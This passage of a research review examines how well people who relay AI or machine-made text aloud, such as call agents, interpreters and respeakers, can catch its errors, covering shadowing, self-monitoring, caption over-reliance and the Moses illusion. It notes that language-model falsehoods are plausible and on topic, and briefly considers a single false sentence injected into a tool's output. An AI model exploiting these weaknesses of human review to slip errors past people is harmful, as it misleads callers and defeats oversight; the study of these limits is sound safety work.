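Gerver's ideas also led to the experiments in Lambert's *Recall and recognition among conference interpreters* (1983), in which trainee and professional interpreters heard passages in French and recalled them in English. They remembered significantly less after shadowing a passage than after listening to it. They also remembered less after shadowing than after consecutive interpreting, in which the interpreter takes notes and speaks once the speaker has paused. But their recall after simultaneous interpreting did not differ significantly from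 their recall after listening.

Since simultaneous interpreters and shadowers both talk while they listen, talking cannot fully explain why shadowers remembered less. Lambert's explanation was that shadowing is a shallow task. A person who only has to repeat words moments after hearing them can rely on their sound, while a translator has to work on their meaning. The fluent restorations described earlier show that shadowers do take in meaning, so a weaker version of Lambert's explanation is more plausible, namely that they do little with that meaning.

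When Lambert repeated the comparison entirely in English, recall after shadowing was significantly lower than after consecutive interpreting, but not significantly lower than after listening. This result is more relevant because most live assists work in a single language. It gives little reason to think that repeating a passage harms memory much.

Even a large loss of recall would not prove that speakers had missed anomalies while speaking. Researchers test recall after the passage has ended, and a speaker can notice an odd sentence, say it anyway and forget it a minute later. Recall also depends on things other than attention. In a 1989 experiment by Viezzi, people remembered less after translating a written text aloud at sight than after interpreting a spoken one, though they must have understood the written text to translate it. Viezzi suggested that they had less need to hold the text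 in mind because it stayed in front of them.

Speaking can help memory. People tend to remember words they have read aloud better than words they have read silently, and MacLeod and colleagues argued in 2010 that this is partly because people remember having said the words. Good recall doesn't prove careful listening. Lambert wondered whether some interpreters recalling a passage about a tunnel under the English Channel were filling gaps with what they already knew.

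### Practice at doing two things at once

Lambert had heard stories of interpreters who could knit, do crosswords or even read detective novels while interpreting. Experiments from the 1970s make these stories more believable. In 1972 Allport, Antonis and Reynolds had people shadow continuous speech while looking at complicated, unrelated scenes or sight-reading piano music. Neither task suffered. The researchers argued that people don't have one general-purpose processor that fills up, and that tasks clash when they involve similar but unrelated messages, which are hard to keep apart.

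This theory predicts more trouble in a live assist than at the piano. A pianist is unlikely to confuse notes with words, but in a live assist the whisper, the caller's words and the facts the user needs are all in language and often about the same subject. How much more trouble to expect is unclear, because checking a sentence while saying it may not involve a separate message.

Shaffer's 1975 experiments with a very skilled typist support the same conclusion. The typist could copy a written text at high speed while shadowing or reciting prose, with no loss of performance, but had great difficulty shadowing while typing from dictation. Shaffer suggested three reasons: the recording set the pace, both tasks involved similar codes, and the typist's own voice may have masked the dictation. An agent who repeats whispers while trying to follow a caller could face all three problems.

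But the typist and the pianists only had to turn text or notes into finger movements, without judging whether what they copied was right. Their results show that a practised person can relay two things at once, but not that someone can review a message while relaying it.

Spelke, Hirst and Neisser came closer to testing review in 1976. Two volunteers read short stories while writing down lists of dictated words. At first they didn't notice when the words formed sentences or belonged to the same category, and they seemed to be copying them without taking much in. The experimenters then changed the instructions and gave them more practice. After several weeks, the volunteers could find relations among the words and sort them by meaning while reading at normal speed and understanding the stories.

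This is the best evidence that a relay could learn to review. It comes from only two volunteers, so it shows that some people can learn to divide their attention this way, but not how many. To see how the dictated words were related, the volunteers needed to know only what the words meant. A relay needs outside knowledge to catch a wrong exit fee, and practice at dividing attention does not provide it.

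The change in demands matters for training relays. The experiment introduced practice and new instructions together, so it can't show that practice alone would have been enough. In a normal shift, a telephone agent gets hours of practice at delivering suggestions but little at judging them. If the result carries over, agents would need practice at noticing errors, and experience with the tool would be a poor substitute.

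Interpreting schools are similarly cautious about plain repetition, known as shadowing. Meli (2020), in *Shadowing*, surveyed trainers and students at the University of Geneva's interpreting faculty. They used shadowing mainly in the first days or weeks of simultaneous classes, to get students used to speaking and listening at once, and did not always consider it effective.

Paying deliberate attention to a practised skill can also disrupt it. In a 1995 experiment by Lambert and colleagues, professional interpreters performed significantly worse when they had to concentrate on either what they were hearing or what they were saying. Experienced agents may therefore speak less smoothly, at least at first, if their employer tells them to listen harder for errors.

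### How speakers check their own words

Speakers already check their own speech without trying, before or after saying it. This is called self-monitoring. People revise about one utterance in ten (Gauvin and Hartsuiker, 2020, *Towards a New Model of Verbal Monitoring*). In a large collection of natural slips, speakers corrected 70–80% of errors in the sounds of words and 50–63% of wrong words.

Speakers appear to do part of this checking before they speak. It should take them 350 to 400 milliseconds to hear a slip, recognise it and stop, but they often stop much sooner. In one experiment, the times from the start of an error to the interruption clustered around 140 milliseconds and again about half a second after that. Many researchers therefore think that speakers check their planned words before saying them, as well as listening for errors as they talk.

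The role of hearing is less certain than this division suggests. When loud noise kept speakers from hearing themselves, they noticed only 19% of slips in which they confused sounds like "b" and "p", compared with 72% normally. They still noticed most slips in which they formed a sound in the wrong part of the mouth. In another experiment, noise did not change how many errors speakers detected late, although they would be expected to catch these by ear.

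Speakers often notice an error internally too late to keep from starting to say it. *Temporal aspects of self monitoring for speech errors* describes two tongue-twister experiments in which speakers took longer to stop after detecting an error internally than to start saying the wrong word. Someone relaying AI output who spots a wrong figure at the last moment may therefore still begin to say it. Stopping quickly is better than finishing, because the listener then hears only a fragment of the figure.

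In self-monitoring, speakers mainly compare what they say with what they meant to say, so the correction rates for slips don't show that speakers would catch half or more of an AI tool's errors. An agent who means to say "seventy-five" but says "seventy-nine" can notice the mismatch. If the tool wrongly suggests "fifty" and the agent means to pass that on, saying "fifty" matches what they intended, so this comparison doesn't reveal the error.

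Speakers sometimes revise what they meant to say, for instance by changing "a glass" to "a tall glass". This is closer to review, because they are judging whether the message suits the listener. But they planned that message themselves, whereas a relay did not plan the tool's message.

People also notice errors in other people's speech. They have no intention of their own to compare it with, but they can use general knowledge, as when they hear a politician promise to "restore chaos and order". Experiments cited by Gauvin and Hartsuiker found that people detect more errors in other people's speech than in their own. A relay first hears the tool's sentence as somebody else's speech and then says it as their own, so they may have the best chance of catching an error before they begin to speak.

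Speakers can also guard against particular errors to some extent. In experiments with word pairs that tend to cause slips, people say fewer taboo words by mistake than harmless ones, which suggests that they catch some of the taboo words before saying them. An agent who is worried about a particular sentence might be similarly alert to it. But this control seems limited, because speakers correct about the same share of their errors in experiments as in spontaneous conversation, even though they would be expected to take more care in a laboratory.

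### Self-monitoring during a second task

In 2002 Oomen and Postma had Dutch speakers describe the path of a dot through a network of pictures, sometimes while tapping keys in as random an order as possible, which is demanding because people have to keep avoiding patterns. The speakers repaired fewer of their own errors while tapping, but slowed only from 4.1 to 4.0 syllables a second, so a supervisor listening in would hardly have noticed a change.

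Declerck and Kormos repeated the experiment with Hungarians speaking English as a second language, and analysed results from ten advanced and nine intermediate learners. The advanced learners corrected 25.6% of their errors when only speaking and 19.0% when also tapping. For the intermediate learners, the rate fell from 8.6% to 6.4%, so the drop was about a quarter in both groups. While tapping, the learners also chose wrong words about one and a half times as often, but they took no longer to break off and correct the errors they caught.

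With so few participants, the exact size of the drop is uncertain. The intermediate learners' low rates also partly reflect errors they didn't know were errors, which paying more attention would not have helped them correct.

These experiments could understate or overstate the problem for live assists. Tapping keys involves no language, and a caller's voice would probably interfere more with speech. But the participants had to compose their own descriptions, which a relay doesn't have to do. The experiments also counted people's own slips, so they don't measure how often people catch AI errors. They do show that a second task can weaken self-monitoring while barely slowing speech.

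Time pressure can have a similar effect. In a 2012 experiment, Dhooge and Hartsuiker found that people naming pictures in a hurry were worse at catching errors before saying them.

### Hearing a word one did not say

In *Speakers' acceptance of Real-Time Speech Exchange indicates that we use auditory feedback* (2014), Lind, Hall and colleagues tested self-monitoring by having people say the right word but hear themselves say a wrong one. Their volunteers, mostly students in Sweden, took a Stroop test, in which people name the colour a word is shown in, even when the word names a different colour. If "green" appears in grey, the correct answer is "grey".

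The volunteers wore headsets that muffled their natural voices and played their speech back to them. During the test, the experimenters secretly recorded each volunteer saying "green" and "grey". Later, when the volunteer said one of these words, the headset played the recording of the other. The question "What did you say?" then appeared on the screen. The experimenters planned four such swaps per volunteer in a test of 250 words.

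The analysis covered 155 swaps among 78 speakers. In 92 of the swaps, the recording's timing closely matched the speaker's own word. Speakers detected 32% of these, including cases where they had only vague suspicions or mentioned something odd only after the experimenters revealed the trick. They detected 56% of the 63 swaps with worse timing, so many detections may have depended on a timing fault rather than the wrong word.

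The volunteers accepted the inserted word as their own in 85% of the 91 undetected swaps. In 35 of these cases, they answered the question with the word they had heard. In 15, they corrected themselves, for example by saying "I mean grey", although they had made no mistake. In 27, they gave the right answer but later told an interviewer that they had thought they were correcting an error. These later accounts could be unreliable, so the 35 direct answers are the strongest evidence.

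The swaps were easy to miss because the Swedish words for grey and green, "grå" and "grön", begin with the same two consonants and sound alike, and both were believable answers. Lind and colleagues expected that people would reject a word that made no sense, such as "mat" when they had just named a picture of a cat.

In *Auditory feedback of one's own voice is used for high-level semantic monitoring*, Lind, Hall and colleagues (2014) propose that speakers work out what they have said partly by hearing themselves. The usual view is that a speaker starts with a clear message and checks the words against it. If the proposal is right, a speaker's intention is a weaker standard for checking speech than the usual view implies.

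Meekings and colleagues disputed this conclusion in 2015 and put the detection rate at 73%. Most of the difference from Lind's rate comes from 129 swaps that Lind's team had excluded because they came after a volunteer's first detection. Lind, Hall and colleagues replied in *Auditory feedback is used for self comprehension* (2015) that people who have caught one swap start to look for others, so later swaps measure how well people can monitor themselves rather than how well they usually do. If only each volunteer's first swap were counted, the detection rate would have been 38%, even with the badly timed swaps included.

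The 38% describes people with no reason to expect a fault, while the higher figure includes many who already knew that something was wrong. For live assists, the lower figure is the better guide to what would happen if somebody injected a single false sentence into a tool's output, because the speaker would not suspect it. The higher figure is more relevant to a tool that made frequent, obvious errors, since its users would learn to watch for them.

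Meekings and colleagues also objected that people do not normally hear themselves through headphones, and might have made the same mistake with any voice. Lind and colleagues replied that this would fit their theory, in which speakers use any plausible evidence about what they said. A third objection was that the Stroop test takes up attention that people would otherwise use for self-monitoring. Lind and colleagues replied that the test makes self-monitoring unusually easy, since each item has a correct answer that the speaker has just seen. Who is right matters less for live assists, because their users also have other demands on their attention and often have no correct answer in front of them.

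The experiment casts doubt on how well speakers can report what they said, since some volunteers were wrong about which of two colours they had named a moment earlier. An agent may be no more reliable about what they told a caller, so an employer investigating a mistake would do better to check a recording and the tool's log. The experiment doesn't measure how often people catch false sentences, because a relay says and hears the same words.

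### Reading aloud while thinking of something else

Speakers may also stop paying attention altogether. In *Thinking one thing, saying another* (Franklin, Mooneyham and colleagues, 2013), people read a passage silently or aloud and were asked from time to time whether their minds had wandered. They reported more mind-wandering when reading aloud, but their rhythm and intonation stayed nearly normal during these lapses.

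This finding may not hold for every text or reader. Reading aloud takes effort, and hearing one's own voice could draw attention back to the text. Some researchers recommend it as a way to stay focused. The measurements also relied on people's own reports of where their thoughts had been. But the readers' prosody was normal, so a fluent, natural delivery does not show a listener that the speaker is thinking about the words.

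Smallwood and colleagues' work from 2004 suggests that people's minds wander about 20% of the time in laboratory reading tasks. If a speaker's mind wandered that often and they caught nothing during the lapses, they could stop at most 80% of randomly placed anomalies. The real limit is probably higher, because Franklin and colleagues found that people understood about as much when reading aloud as when reading silently, even though their minds wandered more when reading aloud.

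Conversation should also hold people's attention better than reading a passage does. A caller asks questions, and an agent who had stopped paying attention would soon give an answer that didn't fit. Attention is more likely to lapse when the tool supplies long passages and the other party says little, as when an agent reads out a legal notice in full.

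## Interpreters and live subtitlers working with machine-made text

Simultaneous interpreters listen to a speech in one language and say it in another while the speaker keeps talking. They train specially for this work, which makes them the closest professional counterpart to somebody relaying words from a live assist. Many now also work with software that transcribes the speech on a screen or picks out its numbers and technical terms.

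Interpreters should be better placed than most users of live assists to catch mistakes in machine-made text. They have to find words in another language, so they can't do the job by copying sounds, as a shadower can. They also hear the original speech and can compare the screen with it, while an agent who repeats whispers to a customer has no original to listen to. But translating takes attention that a person repeating ready-made words could spend on checking.

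### Working near the limit

The interpreting researcher Daniel Gile developed a model in the early 1980s to explain why interpreters make mistakes in speeches that do not seem difficult. Gile (1999), in *Testing the Effort Models’ tightrope hypothesis in simultaneous interpreting*, divides the work into three "efforts": listening to the speech and analysing it (L), producing the translation (P), and remembering what one has heard until one says it or loses it (M). Interpreters also need some capacity to coordinate these efforts (C), so:

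total capacity used = L + M + P + C

Gile claims that each added effort usually raises the total, but does not mean the sum as exact arithmetic, since the efforts may share some resources. Interpreters make mistakes when the total exceeds their capacity, or when one effort gets too little of that capacity at the wrong moment.

A mistake can therefore come later than the difficulty that caused it. An interpreter may concentrate on a long name and get it right, then miss an easy phrase a few seconds later. If the same happens with live assists, a speaker who has just assessed a doubtful suggestion may be less likely to notice an error in the next one.

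Gile also proposed that interpreters work close to full capacity most of the time, and called this the tightrope hypothesis. If the hypothesis is right, interpreters have little attention left for checking a screen.

To test it, Gile asked ten professional interpreters, nine of whom had at least 15 years of regular experience, to interpret a short speech from English into French. The speech was a 245-word answer that Kodak's new chief executive had given at a press conference. It lasted 100 seconds, needed no special knowledge and contained one technical term, which Gile translated for the interpreters beforehand. He counted only flagrant errors and omissions, and asked at least two other interpreters to confirm each one.

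The ten interpretations still contained 62 mistakes, spread over 17 phrases. Only one or two interpreters made a mistake on each of eight of those phrases, so these can't have been very hard in themselves. The interpreters then interpreted the same passage again. Most of them improved, but six of the nine whose second attempt Gile could check made at least one new mistake on a phrase they had translated properly the first time. They had plainly understood the phrase and knew how to say it in French. Gile concluded that they didn't have enough attention available when they reached it the second time.

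More than 40 of the 62 mistakes were omissions. Some of the others made sense, so an audience that knew only French would have had no reason to suspect them. Three interpreters turned "the imaging side of Kodak" into "Kodak's image", and one of them also turned a remark about capturing pictures into one about a "captive market". On the second attempt, one interpreter dropped the speaker's "perhaps" and another replaced it with "certainly".

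The experiment counted mistakes instead of measuring capacity, and Gile calls such methods indirect and rather crude. Pym explains the omissions differently in *On omission in simultaneous interpreting*, arguing that interpreters may respond to the speaker's aims and to how much is at stake in each item. On this view, an interpreter who drops "I can speak loosely" from a chief executive's answer loses little and gains time for something more important. Both accounts can be true, because interpreters who can't manage everything have to choose what to omit.

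Interpreters' remarks give the model some support. In research by Gumul, 108 of 120 interpreters made at least one comment that matched it, such as one about working close to overload. But only 531 of the 5,005 comments Gumul collected matched the model, so the comments can't show that interpreters feel stretched most of the time.

### When the script and the speaker disagree

Speakers at conferences often read from a prepared text, and interpreters may have a copy. *From sight to insight* (Guo, Xie and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey of 50 professionals in which 98% said they used the text when they had one. But the speaker can depart from it at any moment, and professional practice is then to follow what the speaker says. An interpreter with a script therefore has the same problem as one with automatic captions, because both kinds of text are very useful but occasionally wrong.

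In *Multimodal processing in simultaneous interpreting with text* (2020), Chmiel, Janikowski and Lijewska tested whether professionals keep to this rule. They asked 24 conference interpreters to translate a speech they could both hear and read. At planned points, the written version differed from the spoken one in a number, a name or one of a set of control words.

The interpreters relied heavily on the text. Guo and colleagues report that they translated 90% of items accurately when the voice and the text agreed, but 25% when the two conflicted. The interpreters did not necessarily read out the wrong word for the other 75% of conflicting items, because leaving an item out would also have been inaccurate.

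The interpreters were most accurate with numbers, perhaps because numbers are simple to translate. Chmiel and colleagues also found that the text gave the interpreters no measurable benefit where it matched the speech, and made them less accurate where it did not. The test was hard in some respects, since the speech had a challenging accent and the interpreters were working from their second language into their first. But many people on the telephone also have unfamiliar accents, and a readable suggestion is most tempting when the accent is unfamiliar.

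Chmiel and colleagues offer two explanations. One is the Colavita effect, a general tendency for things people see to take precedence over things they hear at the same time. If this was the cause, the interpreters may not have chosen the text, and reminding them of the rule would probably not help much. The other is that they were avoiding risk. A script normally comes from the speaker, who may misread it, so an interpreter who is unsure of a half-heard figure has good reason to prefer the printed one.

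Which explanation is right matters for live assists. Trusting the text to avoid risk makes sense only if the text is more reliable than one's own hearing. A speaker's script usually is, but a caption or an AI suggestion may not be, and an interpreter could carry the habit over from scripts without noticing the difference. If the habit is a strategy, however, people could change it once they learned how often the software was wrong.

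The timing of the work may also have contributed. Guo and colleagues describe a 2020 study by Seeber and others, in which professional interpreters usually looked at the sentence before the one they were hearing. Their eyes stayed closer to what they were saying, two to three seconds behind the speaker. They seemed to use the text mainly to remind themselves what to say, and less to understand the speech. If Chmiel's interpreters did the same, they heard the speaker's number first, and only the written one was still available when they had to say it.

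Two experiments with trainees suggest that people react when a speaker departs from the script. Ma and Wang (2025), in *Examining cognitive processing in simultaneous interpreting with text*, tracked the eyes of 20 postgraduates interpreting from English into Chinese. When the speech differed from the script, the trainees spent a larger share of their time looking at the video and a smaller share looking at the script. This shift was stronger when they had had longer to read the script in advance, possibly because someone who knows a text well notices sooner that the speaker has departed from it.

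In *How do trainee interpreters manage cognitive problem triggers in simultaneous interpreting*, Ma and Wang compared departures from the script with other difficulties, such as fast speech and frequent numbers, among 15 trainees. Departures made the trainees look at the script less and switch more often between it and the video. Most said the departures had disrupted their work. Numbers had the opposite effect, making the trainees look at the script more and switch less often.

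These results fit a strategy better than an automatic preference for vision, since the trainees relied less on the text once it stopped matching the speech. But Chmiel's interpreters were professionals with more settled habits. Eye movements also can't show which version a person said aloud. The tendency to look at numbers is a particular worry, because when a caption has one wrong figure in an otherwise correct sentence, nothing else in it signals the error.

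### What live captions add

Automatic captions come from speech recognition software, which turns speech into text as the speaker talks. They follow a speaker who improvises, but they also contain recognition errors. *Communication Access Real-Time Translation Through Collaborative Correction of Automatic Speech Recognition* (2025) notes that such software shows provisional results and then changes them, which distracts readers. An interpreter may therefore read and repeat a word that the software replaces a second later.

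Captions usually improve interpreters' overall performance. In *Multimodal input in computer-assisted simultaneous interpreting*, Peng, Wang and Chen (2025) had 30 students interpret speeches from English into Chinese with sound alone, with a video of the speaker, with text, and with both video and text. The students did best with both and found the work less demanding when they had visual help. With everything available, they prioritized the text over the speaker's voice and face. In *The function of ASR-generated live transcription in simultaneous interpreting* (Wang, Wang and Yuan, 2025), live transcripts raised interpreters' average score from 58.95 to 63.33, a modest but statistically significant gain.

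The gains are larger for numbers. Peng and colleagues cite a 2018 pilot study by Desmet and others in which students interpreted 56.5% of numbers correctly by ear and 86.5% when a simulated tool displayed them. This is a strong case for using the software, but it also shows a limit on how well interpreters can check it. Students who miss more than two in five numbers by ear will often have no reliable number of their own to compare with the one on the screen.

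Captions can help interpreters even when they contain many errors. In a pilot study, *Integrating automatic speech recognition into remote healthcare interpreting* (Tan, Orăsan and Braun, 2025), four recently graduated interpreters interpreted scripted consultations between a kidney specialist and a patient. The software got roughly 15–20% of the doctor's words wrong, but interpreting quality improved when the interpreters could see full transcripts or bullet-point summaries that ChatGPT had made from them.

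So people can take what is useful from a faulty text without repeating everything in it. But the conditions were easier than in a conference booth. The transcript appeared after the doctor or patient had finished an utterance, and the video then paused while the interpreter spoke. The interpreters had therefore heard the whole utterance and did not have to listen to the next one while they talked. With four participants, the result is also no more than encouraging, as Tan and colleagues stress.

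The researchers had told ChatGPT to summarize the text in about half its length while keeping the important information. The summaries raise a problem that transcripts do not, because a summary could leave out a warning about a medicine even though every line on the screen was true. An interpreter who remembered the doctor's words could put the warning back, but one using the summary as a memory aid might not notice it was missing.

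Interpreters can also come to depend on machine help. Peng and colleagues report results from a 2021 study by Defrancq and Fantinuoli, who watched six students use a tool that highlighted numbers in a running transcript. The students rendered 94.9% of numbers completely when the tool was working and 69.1% in booths without it. When the tool temporarily dropped out, the rate fell to 50%.

By these figures, the tool would have to miss more than half of the numbers before the students did worse overall than without it. An employer who looked only at averages would therefore see a clear benefit, even though the students were less able to cope when the tool failed. If the tool tended to fail at difficult numbers, their difficulty would explain part of the fall. The sample was also very small. But a missing number is easy to notice, and if students struggled with that, they are unlikely to have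 found a wrong number easier to spot.

Guo and colleagues saw signs of reliance in a different measure, the interpreter's lag behind the speaker. They had 27 students interpret a four-minute Chinese speech into English with live captions. The students used the captions heavily, and their lag grew over successive sentences. The growing lag seems to have come from waiting for the captions and reading them, though a longer lag could also give an interpreter more time to think. An interpreter waiting for captions would be further behind the audio that could have revealed errors in them.

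Not everybody works this way. After trying live transcription, some of the trainees Wang and colleagues interviewed said they could handle the voice and the text together, while others had trouble deciding what to pay attention to. Wang and colleagues also describe an earlier study by Prandi, in which some of the 12 students relied almost too heavily on a terminology tool and others found it distracting.

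### Copied, corrected and omitted errors

If a speaker says "fifty million" and the caption shows "15 million", an interpreter who says "fifteen million" copies the error, and one who says "fifty million" corrects it. One who says "many millions" or skips the figure avoids the error but also leaves out the exact number.

An interpreter who repeats a machine's error gives the audience a false figure in a confident human voice, while one who omits the figure leaves them less informed but not misled. Accuracy scores seldom distinguish between the two. Fantinuoli and Montecchio (2022), in *Defining maximum acceptable latency of AI-enhanced CAI tools*, counted approximated, generalised and omitted numbers all as errors, which is reasonable for judging a translation but not for judging the interpreter as a safeguard against machine errors.

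The 25% accuracy rate from Chmiel's experiment has the same limitation. It suggests that interpreters were correct despite the wrong text in about a quarter of cases, but the other three-quarters may include both copied errors and omissions. Interpreters who copied 60% of the conflicting items and omitted 15% would be a poor safeguard, while those who copied 15% and omitted 60% would keep most of the false items from the audience but leave out a lot of information. The accuracy rate alone doesn't show which pattern occurred, though the tendency to follow the text makes the first more likely.

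Corrections are also hard to interpret. An interpreter who never looked at the caption would also say the correct figure, "fifty million", without noticing an error, much as a shadower can repair a word without noticing. To count real corrections, researchers would need to know that the interpreter had read the wrong figure and recognised it as wrong. They could use eye-tracking to establish the first, but would have to ask the interpreter about the second.

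Wang and colleagues report a 2023 study by Yuan and Wang that gives some indirect evidence of what people do when they notice a conflict. Trainees actively looked for numbers and names in live captions, but might look away when the captions did not match the speech. Yuan and Wang saw this as a way to keep the mental effort manageable. Looking away from a doubtful caption protects the audience from that error if the interpreter caught the spoken version, but it does not alert anyone that the software is failing.

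Professionals also seem to copy machine-made text at times. Peng and colleagues summarise Frittella's tests of SmarTerp, an AI tool that displays names, numbers and specialised terms during a speech. Frittella found that even professional interpreters tended to rely on it indiscriminately, and often failed to listen properly or grasp the overall message. A considerable share of errors fell outside the displayed items, even where the interpreter had said those items correctly. For example, if a speaker said that sales fell to 40 million and the interpreter said that they fell by 40 million, a check of the number alone would miss the error.

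Overall accuracy scores are a poor measure of how often interpreters copy errors, because most of what the software displays is right. If captions were wrong for 5% of items and interpreters scored as they did in Chmiel's experiment, with 90% accuracy when the caption was right and 25% when it was wrong, their overall accuracy would be about 87%, only three points lower than with perfect captions. Peng and colleagues report that in a 2024 study by Li and Chmiel, subtitles made professionals more accurate on names, numbers and other important words regardless of how precise the subtitles were. This is good evidence that imperfect subtitles help on balance, but the average could hide many copied errors.

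Weighting errors by severity can hide them further. Tan and colleagues used a scheme that deducts a quarter of a point for a minor error, half a point for a major one and a full point for a critical one, that is, one that changes an utterance's meaning entirely. The accuracy rate is the number of words minus the deductions, divided by the number of words. A 1,000-word interpretation whose only error was a wrong dose of medicine would score 99.9%. For this reason the scheme adds a written overall assessment, and a report on human review should likewise describe what happened at each critical item.

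### Waiting for the software

Software needs time to recognise and display a number, and it could do better if it heard more of the sentence first. Fantinuoli and Montecchio therefore asked how long interpreters can wait for a number. Eight final-year master's students interpreted a speech of just over seven minutes from English into Italian. The researchers had replaced its 25 numbers with beeps. Each number appeared on a screen one second after its beep in the first part of the speech, and the delay grew by a second in each later part, up to five seconds.

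The students rendered the numbers with 97% accuracy at delays of one and two seconds, and 99% at three. At four and five seconds, accuracy fell to about 93–95%. The students stumbled over the pronunciation of about a quarter of the numbers at four seconds, compared with 6% at three. Their accuracy on what the numbers referred to fell from 100% at three seconds to 86% at five. Fantinuoli and Montecchio concluded that interpreters can cope with a delay of up to three seconds without major disruption, which is close to the average lag that other researchers have found in interpreters working without any tool.

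The delays always ran from short to long, so practice probably helped at three seconds and tiredness may have hurt at five. The speech was also slow, at about 105 words a minute, and three seconds could be too long for a faster or more complicated one. The researchers suggest that professionals might tolerate longer delays.

The students heard beeps in place of the numbers, so they could not check the figures on the screen, all of which were correct. Their high scores show how well they could fit a figure from a screen into a sentence they were already translating, but not how well they could oversee the machine's output.

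Even if a machine's suggestion appears soon enough for an interpreter to relay it, it may appear too late to check against what the speaker said. The sound of a word fades from memory in about two seconds, so an interpreter who hears "fifty" and sees "15" three seconds later may no longer remember the sound clearly. Giving the system more time to make its suggestions accurate would reduce the number of errors, but could make the remaining ones harder for the interpreter to notice.

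### Respeaking

Live subtitling often reverses the order of a live assist. In respeaking, a subtitler listens to a programme and repeats or condenses it aloud, including punctuation, for speech-recognition software to turn into text. The subtitler corrects mistakes in the text while continuing to listen and speak. Some services have a colleague make the corrections.

Respeaking comes closer to a real review than most tasks in which people speak and check at once. Respeakers can compare the text with what they have just said, so if they said "fifty" and the screen shows "fifteen", they can see the mismatch. Someone relaying an AI tool's output has only the tool's own words to check. Respeakers can also fix the output without falling silent in front of anyone.

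While live subtitlers read and repair one sentence, the programme moves on to the next. On Gile's model, attention spent on the repair leaves less for following the programme. Holding back a subtitle until it is right delays it, but if they send it at once, viewers may see the mistake before the correction.

Researchers have examined respoken subtitles on a large scale. After complaints from viewers, the British regulator Ofcom set up a national review, which Romero-Fresco and Fresno (2023) describe. It covered 78,000 captions from the country's terrestrial television channels between 2013 and 2015, most of them by respeakers, and measured their accuracy, delay and speed, and how much they shortened the speech. The reviewers assessed accuracy with the NER model:

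accuracy = (N − E − R) ÷ N × 100

N is the number of words in the subtitles, E is the total deducted for editing errors, such as leaving out an idea, and R is the total deducted for words the software misrecognised. The deduction is larger for more harmful errors.

A score of this kind measures the quality of the finished subtitles, not how many errors the respeaker caught. Suppose the software misrecognises 40 words in a 1,000-word programme, and the respeaker corrects 20 of them. In another programme of the same length, the respeaker speaks more clearly, so the software misrecognises only 20 words, but the respeaker corrects none. If the score deducts half a point for each remaining error and there are no editing errors, both programmes score 99%.

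To find the correction rate, researchers would have to save the software's first version of each subtitle and compare it with the one viewers saw. A 2017 study cited in *Communication Access Real-Time Translation Through Collaborative Correction of Automatic Speech Recognition* found that correcting automatic transcripts reduces their error rates. But correctors could lower the error rate by fixing many trivial slips while missing the few that changed the meaning.

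In a 2022 experiment described by Tan and colleagues, Chen and Kruger combined respeaking with interpreting. Interpreters listened to a speech and repeated it into speech recognition software. Another program translated the resulting text, and the interpreters then gave their own spoken translation with both texts in front of them. Their delivery became more fluent in both directions between Chinese and English, and their overall quality rose when they worked into English. Before speaking to the audience, they had heard the speech, repeated it and seen it in writing, so they had more chances to notice an error than a person repeating a whisper. The experiment can't show whether they used those chances, since the improvement could have come from having a good draft to read.

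### Whether interpreters are better at finding errors

Interpreters may copy wrong text because they are generally poor at noticing errors, or because the work leaves them too little attention to notice errors they could otherwise catch. *Comprehension and error monitoring in simultaneous interpreters* (Yudes, Macizo and colleagues, 2012) provides evidence for the second explanation. The study compared professional interpreters with interpreting students, bilinguals without interpreting training, and people who spoke only English. Participants read English texts containing errors in words, grammar and meaning, tried to find the errors, and then answered questions about the content.

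The professionals found more errors of grammar and meaning than any other group and understood the texts better overall. They did better than even native speakers of English, although English was their second language. They did not show the same general advantage for errors in individual words, so they were probably not just more careful readers. They seem to have been better at following how a text fits together, which is also necessary for spotting an out-of-context suggestion.

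The experiment can't show that the interpreters' work made them better at the task. People who are good at following a text may be more likely to become interpreters and remain in the profession, and the students' lower scores are consistent with either explanation.

More important for live work, the participants were reading and knew that the texts contained errors. They did not have to listen or speak, and their only task was to find the errors. The professionals in Chmiel's experiment presumably had much the same skill, yet they accurately translated only a quarter of the conflicting items when they had to listen, read and translate at once. An employer who used a proofreading test to choose staff for a live assist would learn how well they spot errors at a desk, but would need to repeat the test with a caller on the line.

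## Noticing errors and hidden persuasion in AI output

People miss errors even when they have only one sentence to think about and already know the fact that would expose the error. So when an interpreter copies a wrong caption while listening, reading and translating at once, the workload may not fully explain the mistake.

### Missing a mistake one could correct

In 1981 Erickson and Mattson asked people, "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?" Many answered "two", although in the Bible Noah sailed the ark. Psychologists call this the Moses illusion. Büttner (2002), in *Moses and the Ark*, counts a wrong answer as an illusion only if the person demonstrably knows the correct fact, since someone who has never heard of Noah can't be overlooking the error. In another example, from Cantor and Marsh (2017), *Expertise effects in the Moses illusion*, readers often pass over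 a reference to the Atlantic as the largest ocean, then later show that they know it is the Pacific.

In a table summarising two decades of research, Büttner lists an illusion rate of 52.3% for Erickson and Mattson's first experiment, which included only four such questions. The rate was 26.5% in the second experiment, where people judged whether statements were true or false. This lower rate may not apply to a relay, even though a live assist mostly supplies statements, because people who are judging whether a statement is true are already reviewing it, and a relay is not.

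According to Futility Closet's *The Moses Illusion* (2022), a popular account, about half of people still make the mistake when they read the question aloud before answering, and some do so even after a warning. People who read the question aloud can't have skipped the name, because they have just said it.

Büttner's table includes two experiments that come close to relaying. In 2001, Hannon and Daneman had people read questions aloud and answer as quickly as possible. The readers caught 53% of wrong words when the word was close in meaning to the right one and the sentence was strongly suggestive, and 68% when the word was less closely related and the sentence less suggestive. In 2000, Shafto and MacKay played questions through headphones while listeners repeated the words missing from a written copy. The listeners responded correctly to 67% of questions when the wrong word was related in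 meaning to the right one, and 91% when it was unrelated. Shafto and MacKay did not check what their listeners knew, so ignorance may explain some of the misses.

A common explanation is that people compare a sentence with their memory only roughly, and accept a word that matches well enough. Moses, like Noah, is an Old Testament figure with a story about water. A wrong word can also seem to fit because it suits the situation described. In 1993 Barton and Sanford asked people where the survivors of an accident should be buried. When the accident was a plane crash, 26–46% noticed that survivors should not be buried, depending on the wording. When it was a bicycle crash, 73–93% did, presumably because a bicycle crash does not bring burials to mind.

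This is discouraging for live assists because a language model chooses words that suit the context. Its false statements will usually be on topic and resemble true ones, so they are more like the error of putting Moses on the ark than a mention of cancelled flights in a call about electricity.

Some people may notice the wrong name but politely answer the question they think the speaker meant. Politeness would not fully explain the missed errors, though, because people also miss wrong words when they have no question to answer. In a 1996 experiment by Kamas, Reder and Ayers, people whose only task was to look for distortions caught about 62% of the distorted questions, while those who also had to answer the questions caught about 40%. Büttner's summary attributes the difference at least partly to response bias, the readiness to call something wrong, and not to a poorer ability to tell good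 questions from bad ones. A speaker who has to keep a conversation going could be similarly reluctant to object.

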